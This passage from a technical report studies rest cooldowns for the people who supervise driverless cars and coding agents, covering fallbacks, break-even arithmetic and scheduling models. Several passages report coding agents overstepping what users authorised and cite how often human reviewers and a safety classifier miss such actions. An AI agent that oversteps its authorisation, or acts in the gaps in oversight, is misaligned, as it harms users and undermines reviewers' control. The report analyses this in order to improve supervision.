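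With one threshold, the pauses can become too short to be useful. Suppose the system tracks utilisation as a running average with a time constant of 30 minutes, so that the last half-hour counts most. The threshold is 80%, each request takes three minutes and there is always another one waiting. An operator at the threshold takes a request, which raises the average to about 82%. The average falls back to 80% after 42 seconds of rest, the next request arrives, and the cycle repeats for as long as the queue lasts. The best schedule in *Scheduling a Human Channel* has a similar pattern, because once an operator reaches the ceiling, they reach it again at the end of every later task.

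Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting prevent this. If requests stop at 80% and resume at 60%, the same operator handles seven requests in a row and then has almost nine minutes free. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning a boiler on and off every few seconds. A wider gap gives the operator a longer rest but also a longer stretch of work without a break, and more requests go to the fallback during each cooldown.

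### Emergencies, screens and idle operators

A cooldown interrupted by an emergency still counts as a cooldown, provided the rule lists emergencies as an exception. Waymo sends collisions to a specialist team, so an ordinary assistant's cooldown need not delay the response. Smaller companies may have to call the resting operator back. The cooldown should then restart after the emergency, because an operator who spends eight minutes of a ten-minute cooldown on a collision has had little rest.

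The harder problem is getting software to recognise an emergency. A Waymo car in Austin sent a yes-or-no question about a school bus, and a system that sorted requests by type could easily have classed it as routine. If a company avoids this mistake by marking nearly every request as urgent, the operator gets no cooldown.

An operator who keeps watching the screens during a cooldown may not be resting. A cooldown is almost the same as rest for a Waymo assistant, who only answers requests, but Zoox's staff would still have to monitor the fleet. Aurora tells its remote staff to leave their workstations during breaks, which relieves them of monitoring as long as someone else takes over.

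If a coding agent has to wait for approval, it will probably not get far while its reviewer rests. If it can carry on without approval, the reviewer still gets a cooldown, but the agent is unsupervised unless a classifier or a colleague takes over. The reviewer will then return to completed actions instead of requests, and rejecting a deletion at that point will not restore the file. A middle option could be to let the agent continue only with work that is easy to undo, such as editing files in a project that keeps earlier versions.

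A bored operator should not get a cooldown. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how a long period of routine monitoring makes people disengage, after which a rare hazard suddenly demands a great deal of them. More idle time would prolong the disengagement. Count-based and load-based rules avoid this problem because a quiet shift never triggers them, but a fixed rule does not avoid it. A rule that responds to signs of low alertness could also make boredom worse if it treats a bored operator like an overworked one. A bored operator probably needs a different task, which rotation would provide, or time away from the desk.

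### The break-even rule

For a cooldown to improve safety, the operator has to recover during it, which is a separate question from whether they got tired. The fallback must not miss too many dangers during the cooldown. The operator must also be able to resume work easily, since one who needs several minutes to catch up, or who returns to a long queue, may lose the benefit of the break.

These conditions can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose *L* requests go to the fallback during the cooldown, and *K* later requests meet a rested operator instead of a tired one. The tired operator misses a share *a* of dangers, the rested operator a share *b* and the fallback a share *f*. If every request is equally likely to be dangerous, the number of missed dangers is proportional to

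without a cooldown: *a*(*L* + *K*)

with a cooldown: *fL* + *bK*

The cooldown pays when the second figure is smaller, which rearranges to

*K*(*a* − *b*) > *L*(*f* − *a*)

The left side is the benefit of having a rested operator later, and the right side is the extra harm from using the fallback now. Suppose the tired operator misses 15% of dangers and the rested one misses 10%. With ten later requests and two held back, the left side is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The right side, 2 × (*f* − 0.15), must be smaller, so the fallback must miss fewer than 40% of dangers.

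| Later requests (*K*) | Requests held back (*L*) | Fallback must miss fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 65% |

A fallback can thus be much worse than a tired operator and still be worth using, if it handles few requests and the benefit of rest lasts. By the same formula, if the benefit lasted for 34 later requests, even a fallback that missed every danger would break even. An employer should be suspicious of such large values of *K*, because the operator starts to tire again as soon as they return. If the benefit faded steadily to nothing over ten requests, the total benefit would be halved, and the highest miss rate at which the fallback breaks even would fall from 40% to 27.5%.

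The rule also shows when a cooldown is the wrong remedy. Anthropic's paid testers missed about 83% of planted commands early in a session and 95% later, while the classifier missed 11%. If the early figure represents a rested reviewer, the fallback is better than the reviewer, whether tired or rested. It therefore passes the rule whatever the values of *K* and *L*, but there would be no reason to give the work on these commands back to the reviewer. A cooldown makes sense when the fallback is worse than a rested operator but good enough to pass the rule. This might be true of a careful programmer who missed 5% of dangers when fresh and 15% when tired, since the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped.

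### Unequal harm and the cost of delay

The calculation treats all missed dangers as equally harmful. If a miss during the cooldown does *h* times as much harm as a later one, the right side becomes *hL*(*f* − *a*). Turan, for example, made the penalty for letting through an action that a reviewer should block ten times the penalty for one that only needed approval. If all the requests held back were of the more serious kind and all the later ones were of the less serious kind, *h* would be 10, and the fallback in the main example could miss no more than 17.5% of dangers for the cooldown to be worthwhile. If the two kinds were swapped, the cooldown would be worthwhile even if the fallback missed every danger.

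That is the argument for letting serious requests through to a resting operator. But each exception interrupts the operator's rest. If these interruptions left the operator missing 14% of dangers afterwards instead of 10%, the benefit would shrink by four-fifths, and the fallback's limit would be 20%.

The rule also ignores the harm caused by delay, so it makes a queue look better than it is. A queue gives the held-back requests to the same operator after the rest, so *f* equals *b* and the rule is satisfied whenever rest helps at all. But the queue delays every request it holds, including the harmless ones. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. With 12 requests in total, two of them delayed, the rested operator would catch an extra 12 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.006 dangerous requests on average. The cooldown would be worthwhile only if missing a dangerous request were more than 333 times as bad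 as a delay. That could easily be true for a programmer whose agent is idle for 15 minutes, but for a car stopped in traffic, the delay may itself be dangerous.

Finally, the rule does not count needless interventions. A fallback that blocked every action would miss no dangers and pass, but no work would get done. This matters for software because designers can often choose between missing more dangers and blocking more harmless actions. Claude Code's classifier, for example, runs a fast filter, then checks whatever it flags more carefully. According to Anthropic, the filter alone missed 6.6% of cases of overstepping and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. A designer could use only the filter while a reviewer rests and hold the blocked actions until the reviewer returns. This would hold about 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions instead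 of four.

### Choosing a fallback

The same fallback can have very different consequences for a car and a coding agent.

| Fallback | Driverless car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The car waits, possibly in a traffic lane | The agent waits, and the programmer loses time |
| Another operator | A free assistant answers | Usually nobody is available |
| Safe stop | The car pulls over if it can | The agent stops, usually without harm |
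| The system's own decision | The car acts on its own judgement | A classifier allows or blocks the action |

The obvious choice for a company like Waymo, where software automatically reassigns the tasks of an assistant who logs out, is to give the work to another operator. This works while the other assistants have time to spare. Suppose 70 assistants are each busy 78% of the time and a cooldown starts at 80%. If two of them rest at once, the load on the other 68 rises to just over 80%, and they all qualify for a cooldown too. An employer could prevent this by limiting how many people rest at a time, but then some would have to keep working after reaching the threshold for a cooldown.

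Stopping is normally the safest fallback for a coding agent, since an idle program doesn't obstruct anyone. An exception would be an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records. If Claude Code is running without a user interface and the classifier has blocked too many actions, Claude Code ends the session because there is nobody to ask.

Letting the classifier decide keeps the agent working during a break, but the classifier sometimes allows dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A programmer who asked the agent to "clean up" some code, for instance, might not have meant it to overwrite the code's shared history, but is resting and not there to clarify. Programmers can reduce the problem by stating before a break what the agent may not do.

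### When a stopped car is the fallback

Companies describe a safe stop as the final safeguard for driverless vehicles. Motional says its cars stop before asking for help in an ambiguous situation, and that if remote staff cannot resolve it, the car stays there and the company may send someone out. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out that a plan to pull over assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance. A car that needs help because roadworks have closed its lane may have nowhere safe to pull over.

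A stationary car can also endanger people outside it, for example by delaying an ambulance crew, and the delay is the same whether the car stopped because of a software fault or because its assistant was resting. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US road safety regulator said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that the state adopted rules on licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

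Stopping can also create more work than it saves. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. The company told Senator Markey in a letter that this lets them move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. A question that an assistant could have answered in seconds may therefore end with someone having to move the car. A car that is blocking a road should be exempt from any cooldown, even if the original question was routine.

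For simple questions, letting the car act on its own judgement may be a better fallback than stopping it. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, so a short cooldown would often change nothing. The company has not published error rates for the cars' answers or the assistants', so outsiders cannot apply the break-even rule to Waymo's cars.

### The backlog on return

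A queue postpones work without reducing it. If an operator is normally busy for a share *u* of the time and nobody else handles the queue, then

time to clear the backlog = length of cooldown × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

After a ten-minute cooldown, an operator at 50% utilisation must work nonstop for about ten minutes to catch up. At 70% it takes 23 minutes, and at 90% an hour and a half. The busiest operators, who are most likely to trigger a cooldown, therefore return to the longest stretch of uninterrupted work. A load-based rule might then send them into another cooldown before they have caught up.

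An operator who works alone and rests for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work is available 88% of the time. If requests need more than 88% of the operator's time, the queue grows all day. The San Francisco power outage caused a backlog even without cooldowns, and resting some of the assistants would have made the backlog longer unless others took over.

A backlog of coding requests is easier to limit. A programmer with five agents returns to at most five questions if each agent waits for an answer before it asks again. If a classifier has let the agents continue, the programmer may instead have hours of finished work to check.

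A returning operator who sees the whole backlog at once may rush, especially if judged on handling time, as Waymo's assistants are. The system could first remove questions that the machines have since resolved, then release the rest a few at a time, most dangerous first. An employer that uses a queue as its fallback should measure how many dangers operators miss in the first minutes after a cooldown, since an average over the whole shift could hide a poor start.

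## Whether rest restores performance

The break-even rule for cooldowns assumes that an operator misses fewer dangers after a rest than before it. If rest had no effect, a cooldown would help only when the fallback was already better than the operator. Most laboratory experiments find that people perform better after a break. But the improvement can fade within minutes, and in an hour-long test of professional X-ray screeners, breaks made no measurable difference to how well they found weapons.

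### How long a break should be

*Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) reviews the research on breaks and groups breaks by length.

| Break | Length | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-break | Under 3 minutes | People doing fast, continuous work perform better with such pauses than without |
| Short break | 3 to 10 minutes | This is about the best length after 30 to 120 minutes of mental work |
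| Long break | 30 to 60 minutes | Performance often dips after a meal, and researchers cannot easily run controlled experiments |

Most cooldowns would be short breaks. Bills, who reviewed the early experiments, recommended frequent breaks of three to six minutes and advised against any longer than eight.

Bills also found a reason why very short pauses might help. People who worked quickly without stopping began to freeze occasionally, sometimes after only five minutes, and responded far more slowly than their average. He regarded these "mental blocks" as involuntary rests. Later experiments found that breaks make such slow responses rarer but do not speed up a person's fastest ones. Having fewer slow responses could help an operator a good deal, since one very late answer may do more harm than many slightly late ones. An employer that looked only at average handling time could miss the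 improvement.

Rest seems to help more late in a period of work than early, and more after hard tasks than easy ones. Only a few well-designed experiments have examined this, but their results support adjusting cooldowns to workload rather than using fixed ones.

Schumann and colleagues did not calculate an average benefit from rest because the experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures. Many also used unreliable tests or too few trials, and participants who improve with practice while they tire may show no decline. The range of 3 to 10 minutes is therefore a rule of thumb, based mostly on students doing artificial tasks.

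### Watching and waiting are not rest

A person who has to stay ready for a signal is not resting, even if nothing happens. Schumann and colleagues exclude monitoring and standby from their definition of a break because people doing either cannot disengage from the task. In reaction-time tests with several seconds between signals, lapses occur much as they do in continuous work.

A remote assistant waiting for the next question is in the same position. Utilisation is low, but the assistant still has to be ready to answer. An employer should not assume that ten idle minutes on duty restore an operator as well as ten minutes off duty. For the same reason, a resting operator should not have to listen for emergencies if a colleague can do it.

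Unwanted delays are not restful. People often become distressed when they have to wait for a slow computer, and a programmer in the middle of an urgent repair might feel the same about a compulsory 15-minute pause. People also tend to remember unfinished tasks and want to return to them, so a cooldown between tasks is likely to be more restful than one that interrupts a task.

### Resting or changing task

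In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011), Ariga and Lleras proposed that people lose focus because they hold the same goal in mind for too long. Lleras compared this to the way people stop noticing the clothes on their skin. If that is right, a moment spent on something else should be enough to renew the goal.

They gave 84 people a repetitive computer task lasting 50 minutes. One group first memorised four digits and had to respond if any of them appeared on the screen, which happened twice. This group's performance did not decline. It did decline in the other three groups:

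- One group did the task with no digits to memorise.
- Another memorised the digits, but none appeared during the task.
- The last saw the digits on the screen but had instructions to ignore them.

The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* described the two responses to digits as "brief breaks", although the participants never rested. Each group had only about 21 people, so the result needs confirmation, and similar switches did not slow the decline in at least one later experiment. Designing a cooldown of a few seconds on this evidence would be risky.

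Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, compared a change of task with complete rest. Participants watched a display for visual signals, then either rested, watched for letters and numbers instead, or continued the original task. Schumann and colleagues report that in experiments of this kind, people performed best after rest, less well after a change of task, and worst without any interruption. This pattern fits the overload theory, in which work uses up mental resources, because a second demanding task should give those resources little chance to recover.

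Other experiments have found that switching to another demanding task also helps. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, used a version of Mackworth's clock test and gave some participants a rest and others a different visual task. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* (Steinkrauss, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) reports that both the rest and the different task made participants respond faster.

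Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025), in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, tested 45 students. Digits appeared one after another, and the students had to press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, one group rested by watching a landscape film for three minutes, another did a different mental test, and the third kept going. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that kept going. Its change in accuracy differed significantly from that of the group that switched tasks, but not quite from that of the group that rested.

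The two interruptions may have helped in different ways. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making to the students' responses, and the results suggested that rest preserved the students' ability to recognise a 3, while the change of task made them more cautious before pressing the key. A reviewer who has started to approve commands by reflex might benefit from either.

Students in all three groups reported that their minds wandered more and more often, and neither interruption stopped this. The benefit appeared only when they said they were concentrating. A rested reviewer can therefore still drift off and approve a command without taking it in.

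### How quickly the benefit fades

In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) measured how people performed right after a break and again towards the end of the task. Nineteen young adults pressed a key whenever a red dot appeared, about every six seconds, for 30 minutes in all. Each did this three times, roughly a week apart: once without stopping, once with a 15-minute seated rest in the middle, and once with 15 minutes on an exercise bike instead.

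| Break halfway through | Increase in reaction time from first to last three minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| Seated rest | 8.3% |
| Cycling | 7.0% |

Reaction times improved immediately after both kinds of break. But by the last three minutes, participants were clearly slower than at the start in every session, and the three increases in the table did not differ significantly. Performance was therefore clearly better for less than 15 minutes after a 15-minute rest.

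The experiment may understate the benefit because Wang and colleagues left out of this analysis any response slower than half a second, and rest seems to reduce very slow responses the most. EEG recordings of brain activity showed that slow theta waves decreased right after cycling but not after rest, which suggests that the two breaks work differently. Since researchers have linked theta waves to both effort and fatigue, the recordings do not show which break restored people better.

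Longer breaks may restore performance better. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim that compared breaks of one, five and ten minutes and found better recovery after the longer ones. But a longer cooldown also sends more requests to the fallback. Suppose requests arrive once a minute and rest lowers the operator's miss rate from 15% to 10%, an advantage that fades steadily to nothing over 15 minutes. The total benefit equals the full advantage on 7.5 requests. A ten-minute cooldown sends ten requests to the fallback, so by the break-even rule the fallback must miss fewer than about 19% of dangers. If a three-minute cooldown restored the operator just as well, the fallback could miss up to 27.5%.

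These figures are only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues measured reaction time, not missed dangers. But if rest helps only briefly, a long cooldown makes sense only if the fallback performs almost as well as the tired operator.

### The 20-minute rule for airport X-ray screening

European airports already use a fixed cooldown. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) states that cabin baggage screeners should "normally" review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The rule applies only while images arrive without interruption.

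It does not require rest. Screeners usually rotate to another job at the checkpoint, such as helping passengers prepare their bags or searching bags by hand. CASRA (2018), a Swiss organisation that studies airport security, points out that rotation is harder when screeners view the images in a separate room. Airports that use such rooms therefore want longer sessions.

The 20-minute limit on continuous X-ray screening probably came from vigilance experiments with other tasks, according to Buser's 2023 thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The thesis reprints *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), in which Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the limit with 71 professional screeners. One group examined images for an hour without stopping, and the other took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work. Each screener did the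 test twice, once with a weapon in half the bags and once with a weapon in one bag out of eight.

Performance did not decline over the hour in either group. Breaks had no significant effect on the share of weapons found, the share of harmless bags rejected or the screeners' ability to tell bags with weapons from harmless ones. That ability improved slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up. They also spent less and less time on harmless bags, much as the mammogram readers in England became faster without finding fewer cancers.

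The screeners who worked without breaks did report more distress, though Sterchi (2023) describes the difference as small in *Should security officers be limited to 20 minutes of X-ray image screening*. But the experiment covered only two separate hours, and a small difference could matter to people who do the job every day.

The screeners' performance had not declined, so a break had nothing to restore. The result therefore does not mean that rest fails to restore tired people, but it does suggest that a cooldown can fail because it comes too early. The test was also easier in some ways than the real job, where far fewer than one bag in eight contains a weapon and a mistake could kill people.

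*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the same team's airport study, in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour. Over 18 weeks, these screeners' sessions averaged 35 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for 19 others who kept to the usual limit. The groups found 85.5% and 85.7% of the fake weapons that the system inserted, and reported similar levels of distress.

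Detection fell during a session only when bags came quickly, as Meuter and Lacherez had also found at an Australian airport. Buser and colleagues report that when screeners there examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The share of weapons missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%. A busy screener may need relief soon after 20 minutes, while one whose bags arrive more slowly may be able to work much longer without it.

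These results suggest that basing breaks on workload would suit the job better than a fixed time limit. In the airport trial, only 15% of images came at a pace the team classed as high, so many breaks under the 20-minute rule may not improve detection. Buser and colleagues suggest sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies at other airports confirm the findings. On average, the screeners said that an ideal session would last about 32 minutes and that continuing became difficult after about 39.

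The screeners could stop when they wanted, so the trial did not test compulsory hour-long sessions. Being able to stop may have protected their performance and mood. In the team's statistical model, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as the time spent screening, the pace of work, the time of day and the stage of the trial combined. A single limit will therefore be too long for some screeners and too short for others.

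### Accidents and the time since the last break

In *Rest breaks and accident risk*, Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) studied records from a factory where employees had a 15-minute break after every two hours of work. The risk of an accident rose between breaks and was about twice as high in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one.

Mostly the same people worked in both half-hours, so differences between careful and careless employees cannot easily explain the pattern. The length of the shift alone cannot easily explain it either, because the risk dropped again after a break. But the researchers did not assign anyone to work without breaks, and employees may have done different tasks at different times.

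People may, for example, have been slow to start again after a break. If everyone lost the first five minutes, they would have worked for 25 minutes of the first half-hour instead of 30. This would make the later half-hour look 1.2 times as dangerous, which is much less than double. It is harder to rule out that people hurried to finish a job before the break, in which case the approach of the break would have caused some of the accidents.

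The study is good evidence that risk can build up between breaks, and it is consistent with rest reducing that risk. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for operators at a screen, who can miss a danger without injuring anyone.

### The cost of starting again

After a long break, people can lose the frame of mind a task requires and need time to get back into it. Schumann and colleagues call this a restart cost, and it is the main reason they give for keeping breaks short. In the X-ray experiment, any restart cost was too small to detect. Screeners who took two ten-minute breaks did about as well as those who kept working.

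X-ray screeners have an advantage when they return from a break, because each bag is a new case and they do not need to know what happened while they were away. A person who monitors a fleet comes back to find the cars in different places with different problems. If each car took the 27 seconds mentioned earlier to understand, an operator with nine cars would need about four minutes. Much of the benefit of a ten-minute cooldown would be gone by then if it fades as quickly as it did in the reaction-time experiment. A reviewer who returns to a coding agent's half-finished work has a similar problem. A colleague or a written summary could help them catch up faster, but both take some effort to arrange.

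Performance often falls after lunch, especially after a heavy or starchy meal, although the time of day may cause part of the drop. An employer that compared operators' performance before and after lunch could therefore wrongly conclude that rest had worsened it.

Naps can relieve sleepiness, which an ordinary break does not cure, but people often wake up groggy. This grogginess, called sleep inertia, tends to be worse after deep sleep. An operator who naps should have time to wake up fully before taking requests, so a nap does not fit into a ten-minute cooldown. Until fully awake, the operator is also a poor choice for handling emergencies.

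### Breaks from monotony

Schumann and colleagues conclude that monotonous, continuous work needs the most frequent breaks, and that switching tasks is unlikely to help more than resting. But most of the monotonous tasks in these experiments kept people busy. For example, the students who watched for the digit 3 had to respond about once a second. A remote assistant who has waited half an hour for a question is bored from inactivity and has had no work to rest from.

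Florida Tech describes an experiment that comes closer to supervision. Psychologists asked 87 students to monitor a simulated railway for two 20-minute periods, checking that trains were on the correct tracks. One group had no break between the periods. The other five groups had a five-minute break, which they spent in silence, resting, doing as they wished, watching a music video, or choosing between music and a video. All five performed better than the group without a break, and the kind of break made no significant difference. With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between kinds of break. The results still suggest that a short break can help people whose task is mostly watching.

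The underload theory, which holds that monotony lets attention drift, gives a reason to try a change of task instead of rest. The experiments by Ralph and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues partly support this, since another demanding task helped even though it gave people no rest. However, Steinkrauss and colleagues cite a study in which other cockpit activities distracted pilots and led to more mistakes.

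The difference may be that the laboratory participants stopped the first task while they did the second, whereas the pilots still had an aircraft to fly. If so, a bored operator needs someone to take over the watch during a change of task, just as a tired operator does during a cooldown. Airport screeners have this arrangement when they rotate. A remote assistant could hand over to a colleague and spend ten minutes reviewing recorded cases.

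Physical activity may also be worth trying. In the monotonous red-dot test, cycling was the only type of break after which people were still significantly faster in the last three minutes than with no break. But cycling was not clearly better than sitting still, and participants were more distressed at the end of the cycling session than at the start.

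## How a workload-aware cooldown is computed

The experiments on rest suggest that a break of a few minutes can help, but software that enforces a cooldown needs an exact rule for when to stop sending requests and when to resume. Most published rules use a running average of how busy the operator has been. Engineers have proved several theorems about these rules but have hardly tested them on people.

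### The utilisation equation

Savla and Frazzoli describe the operator by a single number, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = (*b* − *x*) ÷ *T*

Here *b* is 1 while the operator is busy and 0 while the operator is idle. *T* is the time constant, which determines how long past work continues to count. For an operator who starts at *x*₀, the value after *t* minutes is

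working: *x* = 1 − (1 − *x*₀)e^(−*t*/*T*)

resting: *x* = *x*₀e^(−*t*/*T*)

If *T* is 30 minutes, the value for an operator who starts at 0 and works without a pause rises to 0.63 after half an hour and 0.86 after an hour. Half an hour of rest then lowers it to 0.32. Objects heat up and cool down in much the same way. Engineers use the same kind of average to model the temperature of a radio transmitter, as Jog, La and colleagues (2019) point out in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*.

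A simpler measure is the share of the last 30 minutes that the operator was busy, but it can stay the same during a rest, whereas the running average falls throughout. If an operator is idle for 10 minutes and then busy for 20, the measure is 67%. After 10 minutes of rest, it is still 67%, because the new idle period has replaced the first one in the 30-minute window.

Most of this research allows *b* to be only 0 or 1, however hard the work is. An employer could use values in between, such as 0.3 for a cabin check, but would need evidence for choosing them. It is also difficult to set *b* when the operator is only watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" in an OpenAI agent, which requires the user to supervise actively while the agent is on sensitive sites such as email. Software that set *b* to 0 during this time would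 wrongly record it as rest.

### Why idling can raise throughput

In Savla and Frazzoli's model, the time an operator takes over a task depends on *x* at the moment the operator starts it. They assume that people are slow when they have had too little to do and slow again when they have had too much. Their inspiration was the Yerkes-Dodson law, which is weak support for any claim about operators. They also had some data. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, use a curve from an earlier classification experiment, which they call a "loose experimental justification":

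handling time = 229*x*² − 267*x* + 99 seconds

A task takes 99 seconds at *x* = 0, about 21 seconds at 0.58 and 61 seconds at 1. The table shows what this curve implies if *T* is 300 seconds, another task is always waiting and the software releases a task only when *x* has fallen to a threshold.

| Threshold | Time on each task | Rest after it | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 23 s | 21 s | 82 |
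| 0.65 | 22 s | 11 s | 107 |
| 0.80 | 32 s | 7 s | 91 |
| 0.90 | 44 s | 5 s | 74 |
| None | 61 s | 0 s | 59 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the operator is idle a third of the time but completes 82% more tasks than one who never stops. The operator who never stops is always at the busy end of the curve, where work is slowest.

Idling doesn't always increase the number of tasks completed. If tasks are short compared with *T*, an operator held at a steady *x* is busy for a share *x* of the time, so the number of tasks completed is proportional to *x* ÷ handling time. Reducing *x* increases that number only if handling time falls by a larger proportion. For example, an operator who is always busy should idle for 1% of the time only if this makes each task more than 1% quicker. Savla and Frazzoli show that if handling time stays the same or falls as the load rises, the operator should never idle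 while tasks are waiting.

### The threshold theorem

Their theorem covers identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals, with a handling time that rises steeply enough at high *x* to satisfy this condition. Up to some maximum arrival rate, releasing a task only when *x* is at or below a certain threshold keeps the queue bounded. Above that rate, the queue grows without end under every policy for timing the tasks.

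The proof starts with a cycle in which the operator does one task and then rests until *x* returns to its starting value. The threshold is the starting value that makes this cycle shortest. Savla and Frazzoli then take a longer schedule, with any mix of bursts and rests, and rearrange its pieces into single-task cycles. If the schedule ends at the value of *x* where it began, *n* tasks must take at least *n* times as long as the shortest cycle. Therefore, no schedule can be faster in the long run than starting every task at the threshold.

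A threshold can also help an operator recover after a surge. Suppose a request arrives every 45 seconds and the software sends each one as soon as the operator is free. On the example curve, an operator who starts requests with *x* at about 0.49 can keep up indefinitely. But if a surge pushes *x* above about 0.86, the slower handling raises *x* further, until each request takes 61 seconds. The queue then keeps growing even though requests are arriving at the normal rate again. Under a threshold rule, the operator would idle until handling times recovered.

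The threshold needs to be exact only when the operator is working close to the limit. At 80 requests an hour, any threshold between about 0.49 and 0.86 keeps the queue bounded. The choice still affects the operator's workload. The operator would be busy 51% of the time if each request started at the lower value and 87% if each started at the higher one.

*Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) proves that a threshold policy still achieves the highest possible rate when the operator's state changes partly at random. *Queueing Subject To Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2020) addresses this choice between thresholds. It gives a way to calculate the smallest share of time an operator must work to keep the queue stable, and policies that come as close to that minimum as desired. The second result is probably more useful to an employer that has enough staff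 and wants to avoid tiring them.

### The length of the cooldown

The resting equation also gives the length of a cooldown. If *x* must fall to a threshold before the next request, then

cooldown = *T* × ln(*x* ÷ threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a time constant of 30 minutes and a threshold of 0.60. An operator who starts a 6-minute intervention at 0.60 finishes at 1 − 0.40 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.67, and needs a cooldown of 30 × ln(0.67 ÷ 0.60), or about 3.4 minutes. An operator who starts at the same value and spends 42 minutes on a collision finishes at about 0.90 and needs about 12 minutes.

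| | After 6 minutes of work | After 42 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| *x* at the end of the work | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Computed cooldown | 3.4 min | 12.2 min |
| *x* after a fixed 5-minute cooldown | 0.57 | 0.76 |

A fixed 5-minute rule would keep the first operator away about a minute and a half longer than necessary. It would bring the second back seven minutes too early, with *x* still at 0.76.

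Since *x* can't exceed 1, a cooldown with these settings can't last longer than 30 × ln(1 ÷ 0.60), or 15.3 minutes. An operator who works for 90 minutes without a pause would get 14.7 minutes, and one who works for four hours would get only about half a minute more. A rule based on this formula therefore can't replace a limit on shift length.

*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses the same formula in a design for drone surveillance. A drone flies between four regions and sends images to an operator, who decides whether each one shows anything abnormal. Software recommends how long to spend on each image and when to rest. Once *x* passes 0.85, the operator rests until *x* falls to 0.70. With a time constant of 30 minutes, this rest would last at least 5.8 minutes.

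In Srivastava and colleagues' example, an operator at 0.85 needs 8.6 units of time to start on an image, while one at 0.70 needs only 1.2. The rest period removes this delay but not fatigue, which they calculate separately from the time of day and how long the operator has been awake. They left out boredom because they found no mathematical model of it with enough evidence. The design exists only in simulation, and they list testing it in practice as future work.

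### A floor as well as a ceiling

If too little work also impairs operators, a cooldown can last too long. Bastopcu and Ulukus, in *Scheduling a Human Channel*, set a minimum for *x* as well as a maximum. Their operator has a fixed total time for a fixed number of similar tasks. Spending longer on a task always improves the result, but each extra minute improves it less than the one before.

The best schedule keeps *x* as high as the rules allow. The operator works without a break until reaching the ceiling, then alternates rest and work. In one example, the floor is 0.40, the ceiling is 0.85 and the operator starts at 0.70 with three tasks. If the time constant is 30 minutes, the session lasts 33 minutes. The operator spends 10.4 minutes on each of the first two tasks, rests for 2.2 minutes and spends 10 minutes on the third.

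More working time always earns more in this model, so the optimal schedule stays just below whatever ceiling the employer chooses. This does not show that people do their best work there, and the employer has to base the ceiling on something outside the model.

The floor limits the length of a rest. With a floor of 0.40 and a time constant of 30 minutes, the operator who finished the collision at 0.90 could rest for at most 24 minutes. Software can always enforce a ceiling by withholding requests, but a floor is harder to enforce because there may be no requests to send. An operator at 0.70 who receives no requests will fall below 0.40 in about 17 minutes unless given other work, such as a recorded case to review.

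### Rest, skip or look more closely

*Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-in-the-loop Queues using Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, by Gupta and Srivastava, bases the decision on both the queue and the operator's state, whereas a threshold rule does not account for how many requests are waiting. A semi-Markov decision process is a mathematical model in which software repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, and the situation then changes after a time that depends partly on chance. In this paper, the software chooses whether the operator handles a task normally, handles it with extra care, skips it or rests.

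A careful answer brings a higher reward than a normal one but takes longer and raises the operator's state faster. Each waiting task adds a penalty for every unit of time it waits. Requests arrive at random, and the operator works fastest when the state is 0.6. The software looks for the policy with the highest total reward, counting later rewards slightly less.

When the operator's state is above 0.6, the best action changes as the queue grows:

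1. With a short queue, the operator handles each task carefully.
2. With a longer queue, the operator handles tasks normally.
3. With a longer queue still, the operator rests.
4. With a very long queue, the operator skips tasks.

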